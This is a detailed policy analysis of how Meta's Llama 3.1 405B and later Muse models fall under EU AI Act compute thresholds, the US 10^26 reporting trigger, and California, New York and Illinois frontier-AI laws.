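If the duty to notify began only when the run passed 10^25 FLOP, the Commission might not hear of the model until day 32, when the run was almost half finished and had used about 1.8×10^25 FLOP. Early notice lets the AI Office ask about the developer's tests and how it protects the weights throughout the run. The Commission says it wants informal cooperation during training, which would be hard if it did not know about the model.

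Under the guidelines, a model joins the systemic-risk class as soon as it meets the condition, and its provider must comply from then on. Our imaginary company would therefore take on the Article 55 duties on about day 18, when its model had seen only a quarter of its training text. The guidelines also require risk assessment across the whole lifecycle, which begins on day one. These two statements don't fit together perfectly, so a careful company would be ready to comply from the first day.

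A developer that plans to stay under the threshold still has to keep counting its training compute. If it planned to use only 4 trillion tokens, or 9.7×10^24 FLOP, it would not have to notify at first. If it then added a long-text stage like Meta's, with 800 billion more tokens, the total would rise to about 1.17×10^25 FLOP, and it would have to notify within two weeks of realising that it would cross the threshold.

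The company would also need its documentation, data summary and copyright policy ready by the release, and a company based outside the EU would have to appoint a representative before then. Meta released the same model with none of this in place and has three years from the release to comply.

### Could Meta argue that the 405B is out of date?

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The 405B will be three years old by August 2027. It has already dropped from near the top of Epoch AI's index to the bottom third, and it seems almost certain to fall further by then.

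The guidelines support this argument. The European Commission writes that the standard for the most advanced models will rise over time and is not a fixed level of capabilities. It also says it will assess whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". If Meta can wait until 2027 to notify, the Commission will compare the 405B with the models of 2027. Meta would then have a good case, and the evidence would be easy to collect because outsiders have been testing the model since 2024.

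Other parts of the guidelines are unfavorable to Meta. When the Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced, it also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, and the 405B's compute is 3.8 times the threshold. That ratio won't shrink as the model ages unless the Commission raises the threshold, which it has the power to do. A model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP would be in a better position even if it was no less capable.

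The word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2) is a bigger problem. Every model falls behind eventually, and at the current pace most do so within a year or two. If age were enough, every model in the class could eventually leave it, which is hard to reconcile with "exceptionally". The Commission could reply that the legislators meant the article for unusual models, such as one trained with a great deal of compute on narrow or poor data, rather than ordinary models that have grown old.

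The timing also supports an argument against Meta. Providers must submit their arguments against classification with the notification, and companies that released new models after August 2025 had to notify before release. If they did not contest the classification then, the Act gives them no clear way to contest it later on the ground that the model has aged, since they can request a reassessment only for models that the Commission designated on its own initiative. If the Commission accepted Meta's argument, a 2024 model could leave the class because its provider was allowed to notify late, while a weaker model from 2025 stayed in it. The Commission might well prefer to compare the 405B with the models of 2024, when it met the condition, and Meta would almost certainly lose on that comparison. But this would go against what the Commission has said about the time of notification, and Meta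 could challenge it in court.

Even if Meta's argument succeeded, the company would have to notify the Commission again if it learned of a substantial change in the facts, such as an upgrade to the model. The Commission could also designate the 405B later under Annex XIII of the Act, whose criteria include reach as well as capability. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The 405B's users would be hard to count because anyone can download it without an account at Meta, but the Commission could look at the cloud companies that offer it.

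If Meta wants to contest the 405B's classification, it would need to notify the Commission several months before 2 August 2027 to have a decision by then. Filing arguments does not suspend the duties, and the guidelines set no date by which the Commission must answer. The model's ranking is already low enough to support Meta's arguments.

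## What Meta and the EU authorities have done

### The models Meta withheld in 2024

When Meta released the 405B, it was already in a dispute with European regulators, over personal data rather than training compute. In June 2024 the company said it wanted to train Llama on its European users' public posts so that the models would reflect their languages, geography and culture, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Privacy campaigners objected, and Meta paused the plan that month at the request of the Irish data protection regulator.

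On 17 July, six days before the 405B came out, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not offer its coming multimodal model in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The company said it did not know how to train on Europeans' data without breaking the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and that the AI Act was not the problem. It still planned to offer the model in Britain, which has almost the same privacy law, because it found the British regulator easier to predict.

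The compute threshold was therefore not among Meta's stated reasons, and its releases don't suggest that it was an unstated one. In September 2024 Meta published its first Llama models that could read images, under a licence that gave people and companies based in the EU no rights over them. Meta had built these models on its smaller text models, while the 405B, which Europeans could still download, had taken far more compute. A company worried about the 10^25 threshold would presumably have withheld the 405B and released the image models.

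The same month, Meta, Ericsson, Spotify and other companies signed an open letter accusing the EU of "inconsistent regulatory decision making" on AI. According to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, the letter focused on open-source and multimodal models. The main complaint again seems to have been about privacy law.

Meta resumed its plan the following spring. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would train on public posts and comments by adults in the EU and on their conversations with Meta AI, the assistant it had launched there a month earlier.

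### Refusing the Code of Practice

The Commission received the final Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 and published its guidelines on 18 July. Meta announced the same day that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", in a statement that PPC Land quotes. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He predicted it would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act.

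Kaplan didn't say which measures he meant, so his claim that they go "far beyond" the law is hard to check. A code that turns broad duties into specific steps will always include some that the law doesn't mention, and whether they go far beyond it depends on the step. Two examples in ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* are promises not to train on pirated material and to leave out the work of creators who ask. The second, at least, is close to what EU copyright law already requires.

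Kaplan did not mention the 10^25 threshold either. Meta's refusal to sign the Code could not have changed the 405B's status under the Act, because the Act itself sets the threshold.

Meta did not sign any part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, though most of its competitors signed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so a company could reject the chapters on transparency and copyright and still sign the other.

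As a non-signatory, Meta has to show its compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis, but it could draw on tests it has already run. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a model released in 2026, describes the company's pre-launch tests in more than 150 pages, including tests for cyberattack skills and loss of control. Meta would still have to match those tests to the duties in the Act without knowing in advance whether the AI Office would accept them.

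Companies that have not signed the Code can expect extra questions. Meta's refusal to sign could also matter if the Commission ever fines it, because the Act requires the Commission to take into account a company's commitments under a code, and Meta has made none.

A week after Kaplan's statement, the European Commission (2025) published the template that providers must use to summarise their training data, and gave "Llama 3.1-405B" as an example of how to write a model's name. The example has no legal effect, but it suggests that officials saw the 405B as an ordinary case for the form.

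Meta continued to offer its models to European governments. *Meta to grant EU institutions access to AI model Llama* (Galvin, 2025) reported in September 2025 that the company would make Llama available to EU institutions and to American allies in Europe and Asia for national security work.

### Muse Spark and its paperwork

On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models that succeeded Llama, and kept its weights private. The model ran in Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners could build on it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more closed than rivals' paid models.

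Muse Spark can work with images, like the models Meta withheld from the EU in 2024. But Meta put it on the EU market on the day of its launch, according to Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Because the launch came after August 2025, there was no transition period, and the summary was due immediately. The same type of summary is due for the 405B in August 2027.

The summary gives very little detail. Meta ticked the largest size band, "more than 10 trillion tokens", for text, for images and video, and for audio. It said it had used public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, Facebook and Instagram data, conversations with its AI and text written by other models. In the field for the names of its crawlers and the main websites they visited, Meta referred readers to its pages for developers. It stated that it had not signed the Code.

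The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, partly because much of the information is on other pages. AIAL also noticed that the summary is a second version, from July, and that the first is missing, so it is unclear what Meta had published at launch.

These grades are poor, but so far the large companies that signed the Code do not seem to have published noticeably better summaries than Meta's. AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. It gives the Swiss AI Initiative, whose Apertus model is open, an A and an A+.

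If Meta fills in the form for the 405B in the same way, readers will learn almost nothing about the model's training text. The text's 15.6 trillion tokens fall in the top band, and Meta already published the exact number in 2024.

Meta was also fairly quick to publish its training-data summary. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found summaries from seven providers by July 2026, including Meta but not Anthropic or Mistral, which had both signed the Code. Maynard may have missed some, because there is no official register and each company publishes its summary wherever it likes. In August, AIAL said it had found the Anthropic and Mistral pages more or less by accident.

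By early December 2026 AIAL's tracker listed 80 summaries, including Meta's for Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer. It also listed 46 models whose summaries the lab thought were due but could not find. No Llama model is on either list. The 405B's absence is not a sign of a breach because, as AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains, the lab does not count a summary as missing if it is not due until 2027.

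It is harder to tell whether Meta has notified the European Commission of any model above 10^25 FLOP. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish notifications, and the data summary form doesn't cover notification or training compute. Under Article 52, the Commission must publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which would settle the question for any model on it, but there does not appear to be an official list yet.

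Outsiders can't work out the answer for Muse Spark as easily as for the 405B. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the version Meta published in October has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. For a mixture-of-experts model like this one, only the active parameters count in the Commission's formula. If the three bands in the data summary don't overlap, Meta had at least 30 trillion tokens, and one pass through them would take:

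6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6×10^24 FLOP

That is about three quarters of the EU threshold, and 40 trillion tokens would reach it. Meta may have used far more than the minimum, and the figure leaves out post-training, which can be a large share of the compute for models that reason step by step, as Muse Spark does. The October version may also differ from the one Meta launched in April. Muse Spark is probably above 10^25, but the published figures don't prove it.

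### The first formal requests

When the Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff. According to Soares, 34 of them worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission had asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to start early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, wanted a staff of this size to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

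The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right for the first requests, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described them on the 26th. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

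Safety and security was one of two subjects the Commission asked about, and it sent those questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She added that some providers had not received these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

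The questions on copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published a data summary or had not answered the Commission's informal questions. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026).

The Commission has not named the companies. It confirmed their number on 1 September but did not give their home countries, as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported. Its spokesman said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's security incidents. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had heard from the Commission, and none replied immediately.

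It is unclear whether Meta received a request, and none of the press reports mentions a Llama model. Meta had published a summary for Muse Spark by July, so it would be among the recipients of the copyright questions only if it had published none for another model or had ignored the informal questions. It would be an obvious recipient of the safety questions because it is the largest company to have refused the Code. Borak also lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models had been involved in recent hacking incidents.

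A Commission request for information about the 405B would have been early, because the Commission uses these requests to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55, which do not bind Meta for this model until August 2027. If the Commission asked Meta anything in 2026, the questions were presumably about the Muse models.

A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too. After that, the Commission can evaluate the model, order changes or restrict the model's availability in the EU.

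In October the Commission published draft rules on how long it has to impose a fine. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the limit would be five years, and that any of six kinds of investigative step would restart it, up to a maximum of ten years. On the simplest reading, if Meta broke a rule on the 405B in August 2027, the Commission could fine it until August 2032, or until 2037 if it kept investigating.

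### Open and closed models in 2026

Meta has published the weights of some Muse models and kept others private.

| Release (2026) | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Private |
| August | Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark | Published |
| By 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at release |
| By mid-October | Muse Wonder | Private |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Published |

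Meta said from the start that it would return to open models. In April the company said it hoped to open-source future versions of Muse Spark, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised new open-source models in the family, according to *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3, then its most capable model.

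In October, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to offer good open alternatives, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He also wants open-source AI development to stay centred in the United States. Zuckerberg has argued that a few companies should not control advanced AI, and has suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their strongest models secret, though Meta now does the same with Muse Wonder.

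TechCentral.ie says that publishing some models and not others fits the AI Act's exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The exemption could benefit a small model such as Muse Glimmer, but it can't explain why Meta kept a frontier model such as Muse Wonder private.

The Act could still discourage a company from publishing a powerful model, because it is harder to limit risks or track incidents once anyone can hold a copy. Meta may have considered this, but neither Wang nor Zuckerberg gave it as a reason.

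## The US order's 10^26 trigger and the later laws that reuse it

Only the American threshold was in effect when Meta released the 405B. President Biden had created it without a vote in Congress, under an existing law, the Defense Production Act. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 used the Act's powers to collect information about AI. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies, but gave the companies no direct orders.

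### Who had to report, and what

The order's text in the Federal Register covers companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These companies had to keep the government informed, on an ongoing basis, about:

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights of their models, and how they kept those weights secure;
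- how their models did in red-team tests, and what they had done to make the models safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance for the tests within 270 days. That deadline fell on 26 July 2024, three days after Meta released the 405B. Until the guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

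Anyone who bought, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models on it.

If the trigger had been 10^25, Meta would have had to send the Commerce Department its plans for the 405B, its security arrangements and its test results. Meta could easily have listed who held the weights until it released them publicly on 23 July 2024, but after that it had no way of knowing.

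Under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the order also told the Secretary to propose rules making American cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary decided which models those were, the rules were to cover runs that used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign company that rented 16,384 H100s and repeated Meta's run would have met neither condition.

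### The definition and the interim conditions

The order defines a dual-use foundation model without a compute figure. The model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the text itself, without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

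The 405B easily meets every part of this definition except perhaps the one about dangerous tasks, which would require testing to settle. Its open weights make that part easier to meet, because anyone with enough hardware can modify the model. Meta's safety training would not have exempted it, since a model meets the definition even if its developer supplies it with safeguards. The European Commission treats safeguards in much the same way.

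This definition set the subject of a US government report on open weights, published a week after the 405B, but it did not determine which models companies had to report. The Secretary was to set the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, the order's interim conditions covered "any model" above 10^26 operations, which taken literally would include an image generator that posed none of the listed risks. Because the conditions left out models trained with less compute, however dangerous, Meta had nothing to report about the 405B, even though it was arguably a dual-use foundation model.

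| Interim condition | Threshold | Meta in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations | The 405B: 3.8×10^25 |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Does not apply to the 405B |
| Cluster in a single data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Peak speed of 10^20 operations per second | 24,576 H100s: 2.4×10^19 |

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was below the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations by a factor of 2.6. It would exceed the threshold only if the count assumed that the chips ran at peak speed.

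Biological sequences are strings of letters that represent the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. Models trained on them can help design new proteins and need far less compute than a general language model, which is probably why their threshold was a thousand times lower. Llama 3.1 405B used 380 times as much compute as this threshold, but the condition did not apply because the model was trained mainly on ordinary text and code.

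### Meta's clusters

At 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, the 16,384 H100s that trained the 405B had a combined peak of 1.6×10^19, less than a sixth of the threshold for clusters. They were part of a larger installation. In March 2024 Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, and one of those clusters peaks at:

24,576 × 989 trillion ≈ 2.4×10^19 operations per second

The cluster's 16-bit speed is about a quarter of the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify an arithmetic precision, and a strict official might have used the chips' 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. The cluster would still have reached 4.9×10^19, about half the threshold. Meta would have needed about 101,000 H100s in one data centre to reach 10^20 at 16 bits.

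Meta owned far more chips than that in total. Goldman (2024), in *Meta's AI spending spree is just fine with Wall Street*, mentions a reported 600,000 Nvidia GPUs. If they were all H100s, their combined peak would be 5.9×10^20 operations per second, nearly six times the threshold. But the order counted only machines in the same data centre with fast links between them, so a company could spread 600,000 H100s evenly over seven sites and have no cluster to report.

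The cluster condition also exempted some clusters that could train a model at the US trigger. At the speed Meta achieved with the 405B, about 400 trillion operations per second per chip, a cluster of 24,576 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about 118 days. Meta would not have had to report that cluster, so Commerce would have learned of the run only through the requirement to report models.

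### Why 10^26

Section 4.2 does not explain the choice of 10^26, but the threshold may have been set above every known model because the order required companies to report their plans. By outside estimates, GPT-4, the leading model in October 2023, had used only about a fifth of that compute. The government would therefore learn about the next generation of models before they were built, and companies would not have to report on models already in use.

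Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of the largest models grows fourfold each year. At that rate, it would rise from GPT-4's level to 10^26 operations in about fourteen months. The White House may well have expected the first reports on such models within a year or so.

The cluster threshold fits the model threshold fairly well. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at the 41% utilisation Meta achieved, would take about four weeks to perform 10^26 operations. Together, the two thresholds seem to correspond to a company that could train a next-generation model in about a month.

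10^26 is also a round number, and nothing in section 4.2 suggests that officials had found that a particular level of danger begins there. The order required the Secretary to update the conditions regularly, so its drafters seem to have considered the number a placeholder.

### Meta's plans for Llama 4

The order could apply to a company that had not yet trained a model but had shown that it intended to. Meta publicly showed such intent on 31 July 2024, eight days after it released the 405B. Goldman reported that Zuckerberg told investors that day that training Llama 4 would probably take "almost 10x more" compute than Llama 3 had. According to Digital Trends, he also expected Llama 4 to be the most advanced model in the industry the following year.

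Ten times the 405B's compute is 3.8×10^26, nearly four times the trigger, and "almost" ten times would still be far above it.

The readings of the remark that would keep Llama 4 below the trigger are unlikely. Zuckerberg could have meant the 70B, one of the smaller Llama 3 models Meta had released in April 2024, and ten times its compute would be only 6.3×10^25. But he also said that Llama 3 was already competitive with the most advanced models, which fits the 405B much better. He could also have meant the total for a whole family of models. Meta could then have stayed under the trigger only by splitting the compute fairly evenly among at least four models, but it had spent most of Llama 3.1's compute on the largest one.

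A bigger difficulty is that the order's duty to report covers "planned activities" and companies that intend to build a model, but its interim condition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a strict reading, a plan could never meet that condition, and Meta would not have had to report until it had finished Llama 4. That would make the words about plans and intentions almost pointless, so the more sensible reading is that a company had to report once it planned a model that would exceed 10^26 operations.

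On that reading, Meta probably had to tell the government about Llama 4 by the summer of 2024, including how it would protect the training run. It would not have had to report on the 405B, because the compute condition applied to each model separately.

Llama 4 might also have brought Meta under the cluster condition. A run of 3.8×10^26 operations on 24,576 H100s would have taken about fifteen months at the 405B's speed per chip, too long for a model that Zuckerberg wanted to lead the industry in 2025. To finish in the 67 days that the 405B would have taken at full scale, Meta would have needed about 164,000 H100s. To finish in less than about 109 days, it would have needed more than 101,000, enough to cross the cluster threshold if they were all in one data centre. Meta could have avoided this by training for longer, spreading the run over several sites or perhaps using newer chips more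 efficiently. The duty also applied to companies still building such a cluster, so it could have begun well before training.

Zuckerberg's remark shows that Meta had a plan, but not whether Meta reported it. Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government but not to publish their reports, so Meta could have complied without the public knowing. Meta's exact duty also depended on what the Commerce Department asked of it, because the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports.

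### The proposed regulation and the revocation

On 11 September 2024, seven weeks after the 405B's release, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning the order's interim conditions into a regular reporting system. The proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), also covered computing clusters. The Bureau, which runs export controls and surveys of defence-related industries, planned to add the AI reports to its existing rules on industry surveys.

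According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the Bureau kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. It raised the networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have left out some clusters with slower links. Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and the Bureau would then send them questions. The rule would apply to "covered U.S. persons", according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

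The six-month period would have settled most of the doubt about which plans a company had to report. Zuckerberg's general statement about Llama 4 would not have triggered a report, but a plan to start training within six months would have. Because each quarterly report would have covered the next six months, a company that knew its schedule far enough ahead would have had to report a large run at least three months before it started.

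Because the Bureau kept the 10^26 threshold, the rule would have changed nothing for the 405B.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the Bureau published its proposal. According to Steptoe, the proposed rule rested mainly on the order and the Defense Production Act. The revocation removed the order and its instruction to collect the reports, but the Act remained in force, so a later president could try to use it in the same way. Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, after the revocation.

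In 2026, Trump issued his own order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands voluntary oversight of them for national security, without requiring licences or approval before release.

### From the order to state law

Biden's administration used 10^26 again in an export-control rule in January 2025, but the number has lasted longer in state law. California's legislature was the first to adopt it, in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a working group on frontier models, whose work led to a milder bill, SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois followed with their own laws.

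The 405B is outside every version in the table, because its training compute is below 10^26.

| Law | Status | Threshold | Fine-tuning and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | Separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model: 3×10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |
| California SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Fine-tuning counts towards the total; no distillation clause |
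| New York RAISE Act, original | Signed in December 2025, replaced in March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | Covers models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Fine-tuning counts towards the total; no distillation clause |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; main duties start in 2027 and 2028 | More than 10^26 operations | Fine-tuning counts towards the total; no distillation clause |

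New York took its current definition almost word for word from California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois number to Executive Order 14110. State legislators therefore kept using a threshold that the federal government had meant to be temporary and had since abandoned.

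SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act also had a cost test, which the 405B would not have met either. At the $2 an hour that Clark assumed, Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours would cost about $62 million. A cost test can exclude more models over time, because a run of 10^26 operations gets cheaper as chips improve. The current laws have no cost test, so their threshold depends only on the number of operations.

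The original RAISE Act also covered distilled models. According to JD Supra, it applied to developers that used a frontier model, or its outputs, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million. It would not have covered models distilled from the 405B, because the 405B was not a frontier model under the Act. It could have covered a small model distilled from a much larger one, whereas current laws cover such a model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

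### How the states count compute

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. A developer could therefore cross the threshold with post-training alone. Cooley makes the same point about New York's law, which has the same counting rule.

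The Illinois definition is close to the European Commission's cumulative count, but it does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data. For the 405B the difference is trivial. However, a company just below 10^26 that had generated a lot of private training data might have to include that compute in Europe and could argue that it doesn't have to in Illinois.

The state laws could still apply to a modified version of the 405B. If the "original training run" can be another developer's, a company that downloaded the weights and continued the training would count Meta's 3.8×10^25 operations toward its total. The Illinois definition seems to allow that reading, because it refers to modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The company would then need another 6.2×10^25 operations to cross the threshold, enough to train the 405B on about 25 trillion more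 tokens, 1.6 times as many as Meta used.

Under Clark's assumptions, which probably understate the expense, the extra training would cost over $40 million. Few companies would spend that much on a model from 2024. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the pre-training compute, so it would fall far short of the trigger.

SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations was about four fifths of the 405B's pre-training compute, but it applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. The 405B was not covered, so a company could have fine-tuned it with more than 3×10^25 operations without triggering that provision.

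### What the states would ask of a larger model

The state laws mostly require disclosure. SB 53 applies to developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and imposes its heavier duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois use the same revenue figure, and Meta's revenue is more than 300 times that amount. Meta would be a large frontier developer in all three states if it has trained one model above 10^26, but it has not published enough about Muse Spark to show whether that model exceeds the threshold.

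If the 405B had used three times as much compute and Meta had released it after these laws took effect, Meta would have had to publish a transparency report by the day of release, covering the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use, and a summary of Meta's assessment of catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Meta would also have had to publish a general framework for managing these risks.

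Meta would have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and Illinois, while Cooley gives California's usual limit as 15 days. All three states set a limit of 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for repeated violations.

New York dropped two of the strictest parts of its original act, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and a requirement for yearly independent audits. Illinois has since adopted a requirement that large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted version of the report. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes the state calling itself a "national leader" in setting guardrails.

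Publishing a model's weights would count as deploying it under the Illinois act, because a developer deploys a model when it lets others use, modify or copy it. The act requires developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", so this requirement doesn't cover weights they have already published. Developers must also keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed and for five more years. It is unclear when a model that anyone can copy stops being deployed, so the developer might have to keep the report indefinitely.

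These laws have no equivalent of the EU's presumption, which a provider can contest. Under the Illinois definition, whether a general-purpose model is a frontier model depends on whether its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, not on how capable or dangerous it turns out to be. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further legislation.

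The state laws could also be short-lived. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley. The firm advised companies to keep complying until Congress or the courts act.

One sentence in the Illinois act encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models, such as the 405B, but does not require them to. This would apply to Meta if it has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

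## Open weights: the exemption, the licence and those who modify the model

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation requirements. Meta published the 405B's weights and calls the model open source, but the exemption doesn't apply because the model's training compute is above the EU threshold and its licence is not open enough.

### What the exemption removes

A provider that qualifies does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it does not need a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission explains that publishing a model's weights and design already makes it transparent, but reveals little about the text the developer trained it on or whether the developer respected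 copyright. The legislators also wanted to encourage open models because they help research and economic growth.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It must charge nothing, and its licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The model must also not have systemic risk. The 405B is presumed to have systemic risk because its training used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so Meta would owe all the duties even under the most permissive licence.

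Meta doesn't lose much by this, since the exemption never covered the heavier duties in Article 55.

### The 700-million-user clause

Section 2 of Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) applies to any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2024, the calendar month before the release. Such a company has no rights under the agreement unless Meta grants it a separate licence "in its sole discretion". Users of affiliated companies count towards the total.

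The clause counts users only in June 2024, so a start-up that reaches 700 million users in 2027 keeps its rights. A company that was above the limit that month needs Meta's permission indefinitely, even if its user count later falls below it. The clause therefore restricts companies that were already Meta's largest rivals. Google Cloud offered the 405B on the day of release, and Google's products have far more than 700 million users, so Google presumably had a separate licence.

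Meta had already included the user limit in the licence for Llama 2 (Fortune, 2023), and kept it in the *Llama 3.2 Community License*. The Llama 2 licence also banned using the model to improve other companies' language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, welcomed the change and said researchers had mostly ignored the ban anyway.

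The European Commission's guidelines list licence terms that disqualify a model from the exemption. One is a requirement for additional licensing "if monthly active users exceed a certain number", which describes Meta's clause almost exactly. It is less clear whether other parts of the licence also disqualify the model.

| Term in the Llama 3.1 licence | The Commission's position |
|---|---|
| Separate licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Disqualifies the licence |
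| Anyone who passes the model on must include the same licence | Acceptable |
| Products must display "Built with Llama" | Probably acceptable as a form of credit |
| Names of models trained on Llama's outputs must begin with "Llama" | Unclear; this goes further than ordinary credit |
| Ban on uses such as weapons, malware, military work and spam | Acceptable only for serious risks, and only if proportionate |

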